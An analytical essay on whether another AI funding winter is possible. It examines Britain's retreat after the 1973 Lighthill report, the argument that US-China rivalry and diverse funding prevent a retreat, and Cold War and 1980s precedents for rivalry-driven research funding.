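# Great-power rivalry, many funders and whether another AI winter is possible

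## Britain's retreat from AI research after 1973

An AI winter is a broad, years-long fall in funding for artificial intelligence research and in the work that funding supports, whatever the cause. Popular histories count two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from the late 1980s into the early 1990s. Many people now doubt that a third could happen, because the United States and China are rivals in AI, money reaches the field from many sources, and nobody can take back what developers have already released. Rivalry and money matter most to frontier models, the most capable of their time, which cost a great deal to train. The third reason applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run or adapt them.

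Britain is the usual example of how easily a country could once retreat from AI research. In the early 1970s a single research council asked one applied mathematician, Sir James Lighthill, for his opinion of the field. His verdict was harsh, and the council sharply cut AI funding for most of a decade. This account is roughly right, but historians have since revised the parts about who wanted the verdict, how much work stopped, and whether anyone outside Britain followed.

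### The council and the laboratory

The Science Research Council (SRC) was the main funder of scientific research in British universities, and its Engineering Board paid for AI as part of computer science. In the United States, much of the money for AI was military and came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Lighthill (1973) mentions in the *Lighthill Report* that several British researchers had told him they wanted to keep their work civilian. A group that did keep its work civilian and lost the SRC's confidence had no obvious second funder in Britain.

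The largest share of the work was in Edinburgh. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, traces it to 1963, when Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who was then Reader in Surgical Science, started a small research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. By 1966 the group had become the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, funded by a large SRC grant that Michie held jointly with Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory, who had moved from Cambridge to join him. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, place the department among the few centres then working on AI worldwide, alongside Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Its researchers wrote POP-2, a programming language that much British AI came to depend on, and built Freddy II, a robot that could pick parts out of a heap,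 recognise them by sight and assemble a wooden toy.

Britain's two main AI groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Alonso uses the 1965 membership list of the AISB, the British society for AI and the simulation of behaviour, which has sixty names, to show that the research was not all in one city. Still, an archived remark from the early 1970s refers to "the one postgraduate course (at Edinburgh)", which suggests that Edinburgh was the larger centre.

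The founders of the Edinburgh department disagreed about its aims, and the dispute turned personal. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computers to understand minds. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. The university then split the department into several smaller ones under a steering committee, but this did not help. In Howe's account, the SRC heard of the quarrels and responded by inviting Lighthill to review the field. The council had other reasons too. It was receiving a growing number of applications for AI grants, which cut across its committees, and Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer, the DEC-10, which most AI researchers in the United States used. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also cites a worry that British AI was not delivering the results its proponents had promised.

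### Lighthill's three categories

Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to reconstruct what followed. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge, had made his name in fluid dynamics and had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment. He claimed no background in AI, which was partly why the SRC had chosen him. He read for about two months, corresponded widely, and listed some fifty people whose views he had drawn on. Agar found the bill, which was for thirty-nine working days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40.

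The report, dated July 1972 and published early in 1973, sorted all AI research into three categories by motive. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that replace people at a definite task, such as reading printed characters, translating text or guiding a missile. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, in which scientists build computer models of brain or mental processes and compare them with experimental data. The B in category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, usually in a tiny artificial world such as a chessboard or a table top with coloured blocks. Michie's programme fell mostly into category B.

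Lighthill divided AI into automation (A), modelling the nervous system (C) and the work between them (B). He argued that automation has a practical aim and belongs with control engineering and computer science, while modelling the nervous system has a scientific aim and belongs with psychology and neurobiology. Because the two share little beyond some vocabulary, AI is one subject only if the work between them is worthwhile. Lighthill thought B could be justified only by its contributions to A and C, and he found that it had contributed very little. Robots needed huge amounts of computer time to tell simple objects apart. General problem-solving programs did badly on actual problems. After some twenty-five years, the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club.

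Lighthill put much of this down to the combinatorial explosion. When a program must search through combinations of facts or moves, the number of combinations grows explosively with the size of the problem. If there are ten options at every step, looking five steps ahead means checking 100,000 sequences and looking ten steps ahead means checking ten billion. A computer ten times as fast can look only one step further in the same time. Lighthill observed that programs escaped the explosion only when programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow domain. A chess program's judgement of a position, for instance, came from the chess players who had designed it. This reliance on narrow knowledge hurt category B more than the others, because B's main appeal was its generality.

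Lighthill admired Terry Winograd's recent doctoral thesis at MIT, which described a program that could hold a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table and had given fresh hope to some discouraged researchers. In a postscript about the thesis, he argued that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had only just managed slow conversation about a toy world, and that the combinatorial explosion would prevent conversation about a much wider one. He expected that over the next twenty-five years automation and brain modelling would each prosper by drawing closer to their neighbouring disciplines, that category B, the work meant to bridge the two, would lose prestige and then money, and that AI would break apart as a subject.

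The SRC printed the report together with comments, and the commentators disagreed. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for "basic" research. He wrote that its aim was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, and he did not see how the applied work or the brain modelling could flourish without it. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. More surprisingly, so did Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague and co-holder of the original grant, who objected only that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. Michie complained that Lighthill was unqualified and hasty and had consulted too few AI experts, especially abroad. The charge of haste has some merit. The charge about consultation is weaker, because the list of people Lighthill consulted includes Marvin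 Minsky, John McCarthy, Nils Nilsson and Winograd, all leading figures in American AI.

McCarthy, who had founded the AI laboratory at Stanford, gave the most searching answer. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, he wrote that the three categories leave out the field's main scientific business, which is to study how information and problem solving are structured, independently of any application and of how animals or people do it. Playing chess, for example, seems to need looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. On this view, how to represent knowledge in a machine was the research problem, and Lighthill was mistaken to treat programs' need for built-in knowledge as a failure. The two disagreed about whether AI has a subject matter of its own, which a count of its successes up to 1972 could not settle. McCarthy also criticized the field,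 writing that too many AI papers merely reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and he rated its progress as moderate.

Lighthill and his critics met again in June 1973 at the Royal Institution in London, for a debate that the BBC filmed. *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990) recounts an exchange in which McCarthy, a Stanford scientist, argued that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. The broadcast omitted the exchange, which McCarthy regretted because he thought it would have given viewers some idea of how readily Lighthill abandoned a science.

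### What stopped and what carried on

The Lighthill report harmed British AI research by damaging the field's reputation. In the published version, Lighthill did not tell the SRC to cut anything. He made no costed recommendations, and the printed text omits all his remarks on particular British projects. An overview accompanying the online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the SRC that lasted almost a decade. Howe describes it in nearly identical words, so the two accounts should probably count as one source. The next attempt at a major British effort came in September 1982, with a research council meeting on knowledge-based systems.

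Neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues say how much grant money AI lost, and the best available figure is that the Edinburgh AI department had four academic staff by 1979. The Lighthill report was not the only reason the number was so low. Gregory had left before the SRC approached Lighthill. In 1974 a university committee under Norman Feather recommended keeping AI but scrapping the existing structure. The university put most of the work into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and gave Michie a separate research unit, whose staff would not appear in the department's total. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex that year. Two prominent theorists, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, left the department in 1979, but only for computer science at the same university. Williams and colleagues call these lean years for AI throughout the country, but it is hard to say how much larger the Edinburgh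 department would have been without the report.

Much AI work continued at Edinburgh after the report. Work on the second Freddy robot, the project closest to Lighthill's category B, ran from 1973 until 1976, three years after his report. David Warren wrote the Edinburgh version of Prolog, a logic-based programming language that later influenced Japan's national computing project. Alan Bundy's group built a program that solved school mechanics problems stated in English. Geoffrey Hinton, who later became one of the best-known researchers in neural networks, finished his Edinburgh doctorate on computer vision under Longuet-Higgins in 1977. Unlike the old department, the new one taught undergraduates, starting in 1974, and it offered a joint degree in linguistics and AI by 1982. Teaching tied AI to the rest of the university at a time when research money was short.

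### Who wanted the verdict

The SRC presented Lighthill's report as an independent view from outside the field. Agar concludes from the correspondence that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on the direction it should take, and the Royal Society also casts doubt on the report's independence. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, states in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that the SRC commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify ending funding for Michie's laboratory. This is a stronger claim than Agar's because it implies that the council had already made its decision, whereas a steer is compatible with a council that had doubts and wanted an eminent person to look into them.

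Agar also gives a reason why Lighthill would have needed little pushing. Throughout his career Lighthill held that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. He had urged this on aircraft engineers and fellow mathematicians, and he used the same principle in the report to praise category A and condemn category B. He may not have applied it evenly. Michie had looked for industrial uses for his work, and in 1969 he and Howe had set up a company, with outside finance, to sell POP-2. Agar leaves open whether Lighthill knew of this, overlooked it or set it aside.

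Edinburgh's prominence also made it an easy target. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who thought that the concentration of talent there, the publicity and the AI staff's light teaching had bred resentment in departments with heavy teaching loads. In a 1965 report to the SRC, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with advanced computer science at one end, brain research at the other and a connecting piece marked with a question mark. The drawing is so close to Lighthill's scheme that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken it, directly or indirectly, from Michie, whose laboratory Lighthill's report damaged.

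### Whether there was a winter at all

If the SRC's decision arose partly from quarrels at one laboratory, it is less clearly part of a worldwide winter. Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American-based society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after what should have been the worst five years, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also grew steadily more common in English-language books through the decade, and nearly a thousand people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

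These membership figures measure interest in AI, but a winter also involves a fall in funding, and people can join a society while their grants shrink. Haigh accepts that the few elite American laboratories that had received large sums from ARPA with hardly any formal review may well have suffered, and he suggests that their staff's memoirs have coloured how the period is remembered. He claims that the wider field, spread over many universities, kept growing, and the membership figures are strong evidence for this. They are much weaker evidence about Britain, which supplied only some of the members.

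It is unclear whether Lighthill's report caused the trouble at elite American laboratories. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without direct military relevance, out of concern that the Pentagon had gained too much influence over universities. McCarthy blamed the Mansfield Amendment of the early 1970s for pushing research towards short-term projects, and doubted that Lighthill's report did much harm "except to the British competitive position". Howe, writing from Edinburgh, thinks confidence also fell in the United States, though less. McCarthy was better placed to know, because his own laboratory depended on ARPA money. A closer American parallel is the 1966 report by ALPAC, a scientific panel that three government sponsors had set up. The report was critical of machine translation, and American funding for that work dried up. Lighthill cited it in support of his own pessimism.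 As in Britain, a few sponsors paid for a narrow line of work, and one expert report was enough to cut off the money.

### The council changes its mind

In October 1982 Needham and his Cambridge colleague, the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, wrote a new review, *Artificial Intelligence research in the UK*. Lighthill had consulted both men ten years before, and Needham had endorsed his conclusions in print. They now recommended, among other things, strengthening Edinburgh with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities".

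Lighthill replied to Kingman in November and expressed no regret. He said the changes that followed his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the atmosphere it created had let the university sideline Michie. He was hardly neutral about his own report, but his account fits a quarrel over one laboratory better than a considered national policy on AI. Funding returned soon afterwards through the Alvey programme, Britain's response to Japan's computing plans, and the Edinburgh department grew from four academic staff to fifteen.

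The British case is good evidence that a single unfavourable verdict can set a field back for years when one council pays for most of the research and one laboratory does most of the prominent work. This can happen even if the verdict is contestable and the council helped to shape it. British AI could not recover until the council and the government were ready to pay again.

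## The argument that no such retreat could happen now

Written out in full, the argument that nothing like Britain's retreat could happen today has four premises and two conclusions:

1. When funders retreated from AI in the past, a few of them supplied most of the money, so a few decisions were enough.
2. The United States and China are now rivals in AI, and neither will stop before the other does.
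3. Money for AI now comes from many independent sources.
4. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them.
5. So no retreat from AI is possible.
6. So advanced AI is inevitable.

Most people who rely on this argument state one or two of its steps and treat the rest as obvious.

### Who makes the argument

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to stating the argument in full. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He writes that the recipe is simple, because powerful systems emerge from the right combination of data and raw computation. If one company holds back, he argues, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries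 would carry on, and he cannot see how anyone would persuade them otherwise when the technology is so valuable and nobody can enforce a ban. He thinks its creation was "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor. The passage rests on rivalry and the value of AI, and does not mention published weights or who funded AI in the past.

Amodei thinks some control over AI is possible. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them. He expects this would slow those states by a few years and let the democracies use part of their lead to be more cautious. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies more worth reading than the warnings. Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went further and proposed that the US government should have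 the power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with him about chips but objects that Amodei ends up endorsing the race, on the flat assertion that others will go ahead regardless.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a similar list of causes in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. Boston's summary, which has the same title, lists geopolitical competition, huge financial rewards and an open, distributed research culture. ReadinGraphics' *Book Summary* adds ego and the wish to solve global problems. Suleyman was particularly worried about open publication. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that openly releasing future generations of models would put destabilising tools in everybody's hands. He uses these forces to explain why AI is so hard to contain, but still insists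 that containment must be possible.

The claim that neither rival will stop first often depends on a belief about what the winner would gain. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this belief the dominance doctrine and trace it through the writings of Amodei, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks, among others. The doctrine holds that AI will at some point do most AI research itself, and that whoever gets there first, even by a few months, will keep widening its lead. The leader can then develop new weapons and defences that give it a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Anyone who believes this will think it reckless to stop first, even if the odds of winning are poor. Amadori and colleagues point out that the doctrine's supporters are not confident their own side will win, and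 believe they must race to improve its chances.

Politicians tend to use the rivalry premise alone. When Donald Trump was asked in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he reportedly replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports the exchange in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters. Technology companies had used the same reply before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Mark Zuckerberg giving it to the US Senate in 2018.

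### Three ways for AI work to stop

AI work could stop or shrink greatly in three ways. The argument does not distinguish them, although each of its premises about the present mainly concerns a different one.

| Way of stopping | What happens | Must rivals agree? | Premise that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder's retreat | Whoever pays for the research decides to cut it sharply | No | Money comes from many sources |
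| Market collapse | Many funders leave, each for its own reasons | No | Nobody can withdraw published weights |
| Agreed halt | Rival states or companies jointly commit to stop or limit development | Yes | Neither rival will stop first |

The premise that AI has many funders is a good answer to the worry that one of them might retreat. If one lost confidence after reading a hostile report, the others would remain. In 2025 the number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71% and billion-dollar funding deals nearly doubled, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Even the US government could not do to American AI what the SRC did to British AI simply by withdrawing its grants. Stanford HAI puts all US public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion, roughly 7% of what private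 investors put into American AI in 2025.

Those private investors want a return, and a market collapse could begin if they separately concluded, at about the same time, that they would not get their money back, even if no one decided that AI research should end. Having many investors makes funding more stable if they react to different things, but much less so in a common shock, when one event or change of opinion moves them all the same way. Rivalry between governments does not keep them invested either, because pension fund managers do not check whether Chinese funds are selling before they sell their own AI shares.

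Several writers who take the rivalry seriously still think the market could fall. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a crash that hurts American companies more than Chinese ones, because China has more varied funding. In this scenario the rivalry continues through the crash, and American companies look to the military for reliable income. The Pentagon had already given contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. A commentary in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, written after Trump's return to power, suggests that the rivalry itself may bring on another winter through tariffs on Chinese technology.

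Anyone who had downloaded a model's published weights could keep running it after a crash, so some AI work would continue without investors. But having those weights would not give anyone a reason to pay for new frontier models, which are expensive to build.

Of the three, only an agreed halt needs rivals to cooperate, and it is the only one to which the rivalry premise directly applies.

### What Britain did without asking anyone

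The SRC cut its AI grants without coordinating with any foreign agency, and interest in AI elsewhere kept growing while Edinburgh's programme shrank. The difficulty of getting Washington and Beijing to stop together is therefore evidence against an agreed halt, but not against one country stopping alone. The argument that nobody will stop because rivals cannot agree to do so assumes that no country ever stops alone, but Britain did when American laboratories were among its leading competitors.

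A better version of the argument is that rivalry changes funders' motives. The SRC may have seen little harm in falling behind the Americans. A government that believed AI could give a decisive strategic advantage would be frightened of falling behind China, and would keep paying even after a report as damning as Lighthill's. This is a real difference between 1973 and now, but it applies only to funders who care about the contest. A defence ministry would have a reason to spend, while a shareholder would have one only if the ministry were going to be a large enough customer. The premises don't establish whether governments would spend that much.

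Amodei also thinks AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, and on that view investors have every reason to stay. Even if he is right about the total, they might leave, because they need returns within a few years, from the particular companies they have bought, at the price they paid. Funding for a valuable technology can therefore easily crash. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, compares AI now with the internet in 1996, when parts of it were wildly overvalued and other parts undervalued.

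### Impossible, unlikely, or shorter and milder

People draw conclusions of very different strength from the same premises. The strongest is that a retreat is impossible, and it fails if there is even one way a retreat could happen. None of the premises rules out a retreat caused by a market collapse, so the argument as usually given does not establish that a years-long fall in AI funding is impossible.

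The claim that a retreat is "unlikely" can't be checked without a date and a threshold. The word seems right for an agreed slowdown, though the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds, in the rest of its title, that nobody should count the two presidents out either. The four premises are less informative about a market collapse, and its probability would have to be estimated from evidence about revenue, debt and investors' expectations.

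The premises best support the weakest conclusion, that a new winter could come but would be shorter and milder than the old ones. Published models would still be available, some funders would be slower to leave than others, and companies would already have working products to sell. Stringham expects such a correction, though he earns his living helping mid-sized companies adopt AI and has some interest in believing that the downturn will be healthy. The investor Ruchir Sharma is more pessimistic about the money but also expects the technology to survive. He made the case in the American journal Foreign Affairs, and Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) ("Who will burst the AI bubble?") summarises it in Chinese. Sharma expects rising long-term interest rates to end the boom, with a shake-out among some 70,000 AI start-ups. A few survivors would carry the work forward, so the downturn would be mild for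 the field but severe for most of its companies. The gains in productivity might take decades to appear.

The last step of the argument, from "no retreat" to "advanced AI is inevitable", depends on a premise missing from the list, that continued work will succeed. Lighthill thought it would fail, and he was wrong about a good deal. The premise is much easier to accept today. Amodei notes that AI models now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly write a sensible line of code.

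Calling powerful AI inevitable also does not establish when it will arrive. Amodei thinks it had probably become inevitable by the time the transistor was invented, and both winters in the popular histories happened after that. If he is right, funding can disappear for long periods even when powerful AI is inevitable. Someone who is sure that advanced AI will arrive eventually therefore cannot rule out a winter in the 2020s or 2030s on that basis alone.

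### How to measure a winter

In 2023 Erich Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, defined an AI winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment, because he thought a proper winter must involve less funding as well as less excitement. He put the probability of one by 2030 at 5%. His main reason was that earlier winters had followed AI's failure to produce impressive results, whereas the systems of 2023 were already impressive and widely used. He gave the estimate tentatively, and it is now old. It assumed that spending on a single training run would level off at $10 billion.

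Grunewald's own comparisons include a 49% fall in corporate AI investment from 2014 to 2015, which no popular history counts as a winter. Annual totals vary so much that a single bad year can come close to the test's threshold while the field is thriving. Grunewald later conceded that a halving might not look much like a winter. Requiring the fall to last several years, as the usual meaning of "winter" does, removes most of the problem.

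Worldwide corporate investment in AI nearly tripled between 2023, when Grunewald wrote, and 2025. It grew by about 26% in 2024, according to Stanford figures reported in Ridwan's *Global Corporate Investment Value Trends in AI 2013-2024* (2026), and by 130% in 2025, to $581.7 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. Even the loss of all American private investment, $285.9 billion, would have cut the 2025 total by only 49%.

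Spending on equipment and buildings, a separate measure that covers more than AI, has kept rising in 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). The four expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year (Fitzgerald, 2026; EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). In January their forecasts totaled about $640 billion. Microsoft trimmed its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

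Investors are more nervous than the companies. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, which Stringham cites, those who thought companies were overinvesting in AI outnumbered those who thought the opposite by a record 38 percentage points. Some 52% expected at least one of the largest providers of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. A cut by one company would be far smaller than a halving of the world total, but it could make other investors reconsider.

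The rise in spending makes Grunewald's 5% hard to apply today. Companies have found far more uses for the money than he allowed for, which is a reason to keep the number low, but spending has climbed so steeply that it could now halve without anyone giving up on AI. Half of the 2025 investment total would be about $291 billion, more than the world invested in 2024, when hardly anyone thought the field was short of funds. Half of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026 would be about $365 billion, against roughly $250 billion in 2024. A lasting fall of that size would still meet the definition of a winter and ruin many companies that had borrowed to build.

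## Whether rivalry kept money flowing in the past

The belief that neither the United States nor China will stop AI development first is an instance of a more general idea, that competition forces states to adopt powerful technology whether or not they like it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later specialised in AI governance, made a careful case for this idea in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. His argument is persuasive about long stretches of history, but research budgets run for years rather than centuries. Since the 1950s, governments have several times abandoned a technology while a rival was still working on it.

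### Competition over the long run

Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to criticize theories for overstating technology's power over society. Dafoe uses it more neutrally, for claims that technology develops partly on its own course and changes society as it does. Constructivists argue instead that people decide, through politics, business and habit, which technologies succeed and what form they take. A constructivist would cite episodes like the Lighthill affair, which involved personal quarrels and one mathematician's taste in research.

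Dafoe calls his mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in their technologies and in the armies, firms and laws that go with them, and some of these combinations make a society richer or better at war. A society with such an advantage may conquer its neighbours or take their markets, and neighbours who expect this may copy it to protect themselves. After repeated competition, most of the surviving societies have the technologies that give an advantage, even if few people in any of them wanted that outcome. A society can still refuse a machine or a weapon it dislikes, but under hard competition it falls further behind its rivals until it adopts the technology or collapses.

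Dafoe thinks both views can be right, depending mainly on the scale. His mechanism needs many societies and plenty of time, so it predicts broad directions over generations. Accident and choice can matter far more within one country or over one decade. Britain neglected AI for about nine years after 1973, and no foreign power conquered it or captured its markets as a result.

Statistical evidence supports the link between competition and technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that over about two hundred years, states adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. They argue that leaders who fear attack or coercion are readier to enact policies that speed adoption.

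But adopting a technology is a different decision from paying for research. Milner and Solstad point out that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. A nineteenth-century government that watched a neighbour's railways carry troops to the border knew that railways worked, whereas a government funding AI research in 1965 or 1985 did not know whether the technology it wanted could exist. A technology gives nobody an advantage until it works, so before then a rival can affect funders' spending only by changing their guesses about how valuable the technology would be and how likely they are to obtain it.

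### Machine translation in the Cold War

The United States started paying for machine translation largely because of the Soviet Union. In 1948 about a third of the scientific papers published in languages other than English were in Russian, according to Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017), and very few American scientists could read them. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a computer translating Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules.

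Soviet researchers began their own work the next year. Early in 1956 they published a review of the Georgetown demonstration and announced that they had already gone beyond it. By 1960 the CIA, Army, Navy, Air Force and National Science Foundation (NSF) were all sponsoring American research, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960). A CIA witness told the committee that the Soviet programme "considerably exceeds our own in scope and size", although a shortage of computer time had kept it mostly theoretical. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had written that early access to Soviet technical literature in English would serve national security well.

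The most alarming estimate came from Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown project. He thought the CIA had understated the Soviet effort, put the number of specialists at between 700 and 1,000, and said the Soviet system was already operating for some languages. Dostert had an interest in Congress believing this, because the CIA was funding his work. Its direct grants to Georgetown eventually came to more than $1.3 million. But even the CIA's more cautious account described all the conditions people now cite as a guarantee against retreat, with a military rival running a bigger programme and several powerful agencies wanting the product.

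The money ran out despite the rivalry. In October 1963 the director of the NSF, acting also for the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee decided that the government could support research in the field either because the science was challenging and relevant or because the work promised early practical gains. It concluded that the sponsors had mostly wanted practical gains, and judged the work by that standard.

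ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that no one had produced a machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of one. After eight years' work, the Georgetown group had needed human editors to produce anything useful, and the edited version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary translation. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The Air Force's machine system took an average of 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because of delays in editing and production.

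The committee also wrote that "there is no emergency in the field of translation". Scientists could learn to read Russian in their own subject in 200 hours or less. About 500 translators were registered with the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The main government translation service could have doubled its output immediately.

Cold War rivalry gave the US government a strong reason to read Soviet science, but that did not protect research on machine translation. The government kept paying for translation after it had stopped paying for translating machines. ALPAC accepted the need to read Soviet work but found that people could do the translating. The NSF was already paying for complete English versions of thirty journals. In 1955 the American Institute of Physics had used an NSF grant to start a translated edition of the leading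 Soviet physics journal, which soon had more subscribers than expected. A small firm called Consultants Bureau made a profit from translated journals by paying its translators $4 per thousand words, a third of the usual rate.

The committee knew about the Soviet competition when it recommended this. One of its members, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had done the Air Force's first research on machine translation. He had also written one of the two surveys of Soviet work that the CIA witness recommended to Congress in 1960. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, adds that Oettinger and another member, David Hays, had both left the field, disillusioned with its progress. They knew how much the Soviets were doing but were not persuaded that the method would work.

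Sponsors had started to leave before the ALPAC report, which usually gets the blame for the collapse. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that sponsors had become more pessimistic over the previous four or five years and had reduced their funding. The first cuts therefore came in about 1962, only two years after the CIA's testimony about the Soviet lead. Hutchins lists projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan that ended in 1962, and one at Harvard that ended in 1964. The Georgetown group received no funding after 1963. After the report, substantial American funding for the field stopped for about twenty years, although a project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975.

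Spending on machine translation was small by Cold War standards. In the chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, the committee put ten years' spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million, which was more than the government spent on translation in a year. Hutchins thinks the true figure for American machine translation research may have been nearer $12 million or $13 million, since much of the Air Force's share probably went on computer equipment. A government could drop a programme of that size with little political trouble. This weakens the comparison with AI today, where hundreds of billions of dollars and many jobs are at stake.

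The Soviet programme seems to have declined at about the same time. Gordin (2020), in *The forgetting and rediscovery of Soviet machine translation*, notes that historians typically place a single Soviet boom between about 1955 and 1965, and that the two countries were explicitly competing. Both rivals spent heavily on machine translation and lost enthusiasm for it within a few years of each other, without any agreement to stop. The dates don't establish that one side's retreat caused the other's. A simpler explanation is that translating well requires a machine to understand the text, and nobody in either country knew how to build one that could.

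Hutchins criticises ALPAC for considering only the government's need to read Russian and ignoring the needs of commerce. Research continued in Europe and Japan, and in his judgement American work on handling several languages by computer suffered for two decades. This fits Dafoe's view that refusal leads to a slow loss of ground. But the loss came too late to affect the decision to give up, and the countries that gained did not include the Soviet Union, whose programme had frightened Congress in 1960.

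### Fear of Japan in the 1980s

Fear of a foreign competitor again brought public money to AI in the early 1980s. This time the competitor was Japan, an American ally, and the rivalry was industrial. In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer that would reason with stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, did more than anyone to turn this into an American emergency. He specialised in expert systems, programs that apply several hundred or more rules drawn from human specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosing infections. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Feigenbaum's hugely successful campaign to persuade Americans that only massive public investment in expert systems could keep Japan from overtaking them in computing,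 as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He wanted a national plan modelled on the space shuttle. He also co-founded three companies during his career. Like Dostert twenty years before, he warned of a foreign lead in a field where he stood to benefit from the response.

Several governments and companies responded within about two years.

| Programme | Who paid | Start | Money | What became of it |
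|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | 1982 | More than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) over ten years | Ran its planned term, to 1992 |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | American companies, with government encouragement | 1982 | Members' contributions | Began to break up in 1994 |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA, as ARPA was now called | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | Lost its flagship vehicle in 1987; DARPA then turned to high-performance computing |
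| Alvey | British government and industry | 1983 | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public | Ended in 1988 with no successor of similar size |
| ESPRIT | European Community and industry | 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for the first phase | Renewed through the 1990s |

These programmes are the best historical evidence for the rivalry premise, because fear of a competitor demonstrably led governments to spend. The clearest example is Britain, where Alvey ended the retreat from AI funding that followed Lighthill's report. But the premise is that rivalry stops funders from leaving, and the 1980s support that much less well.

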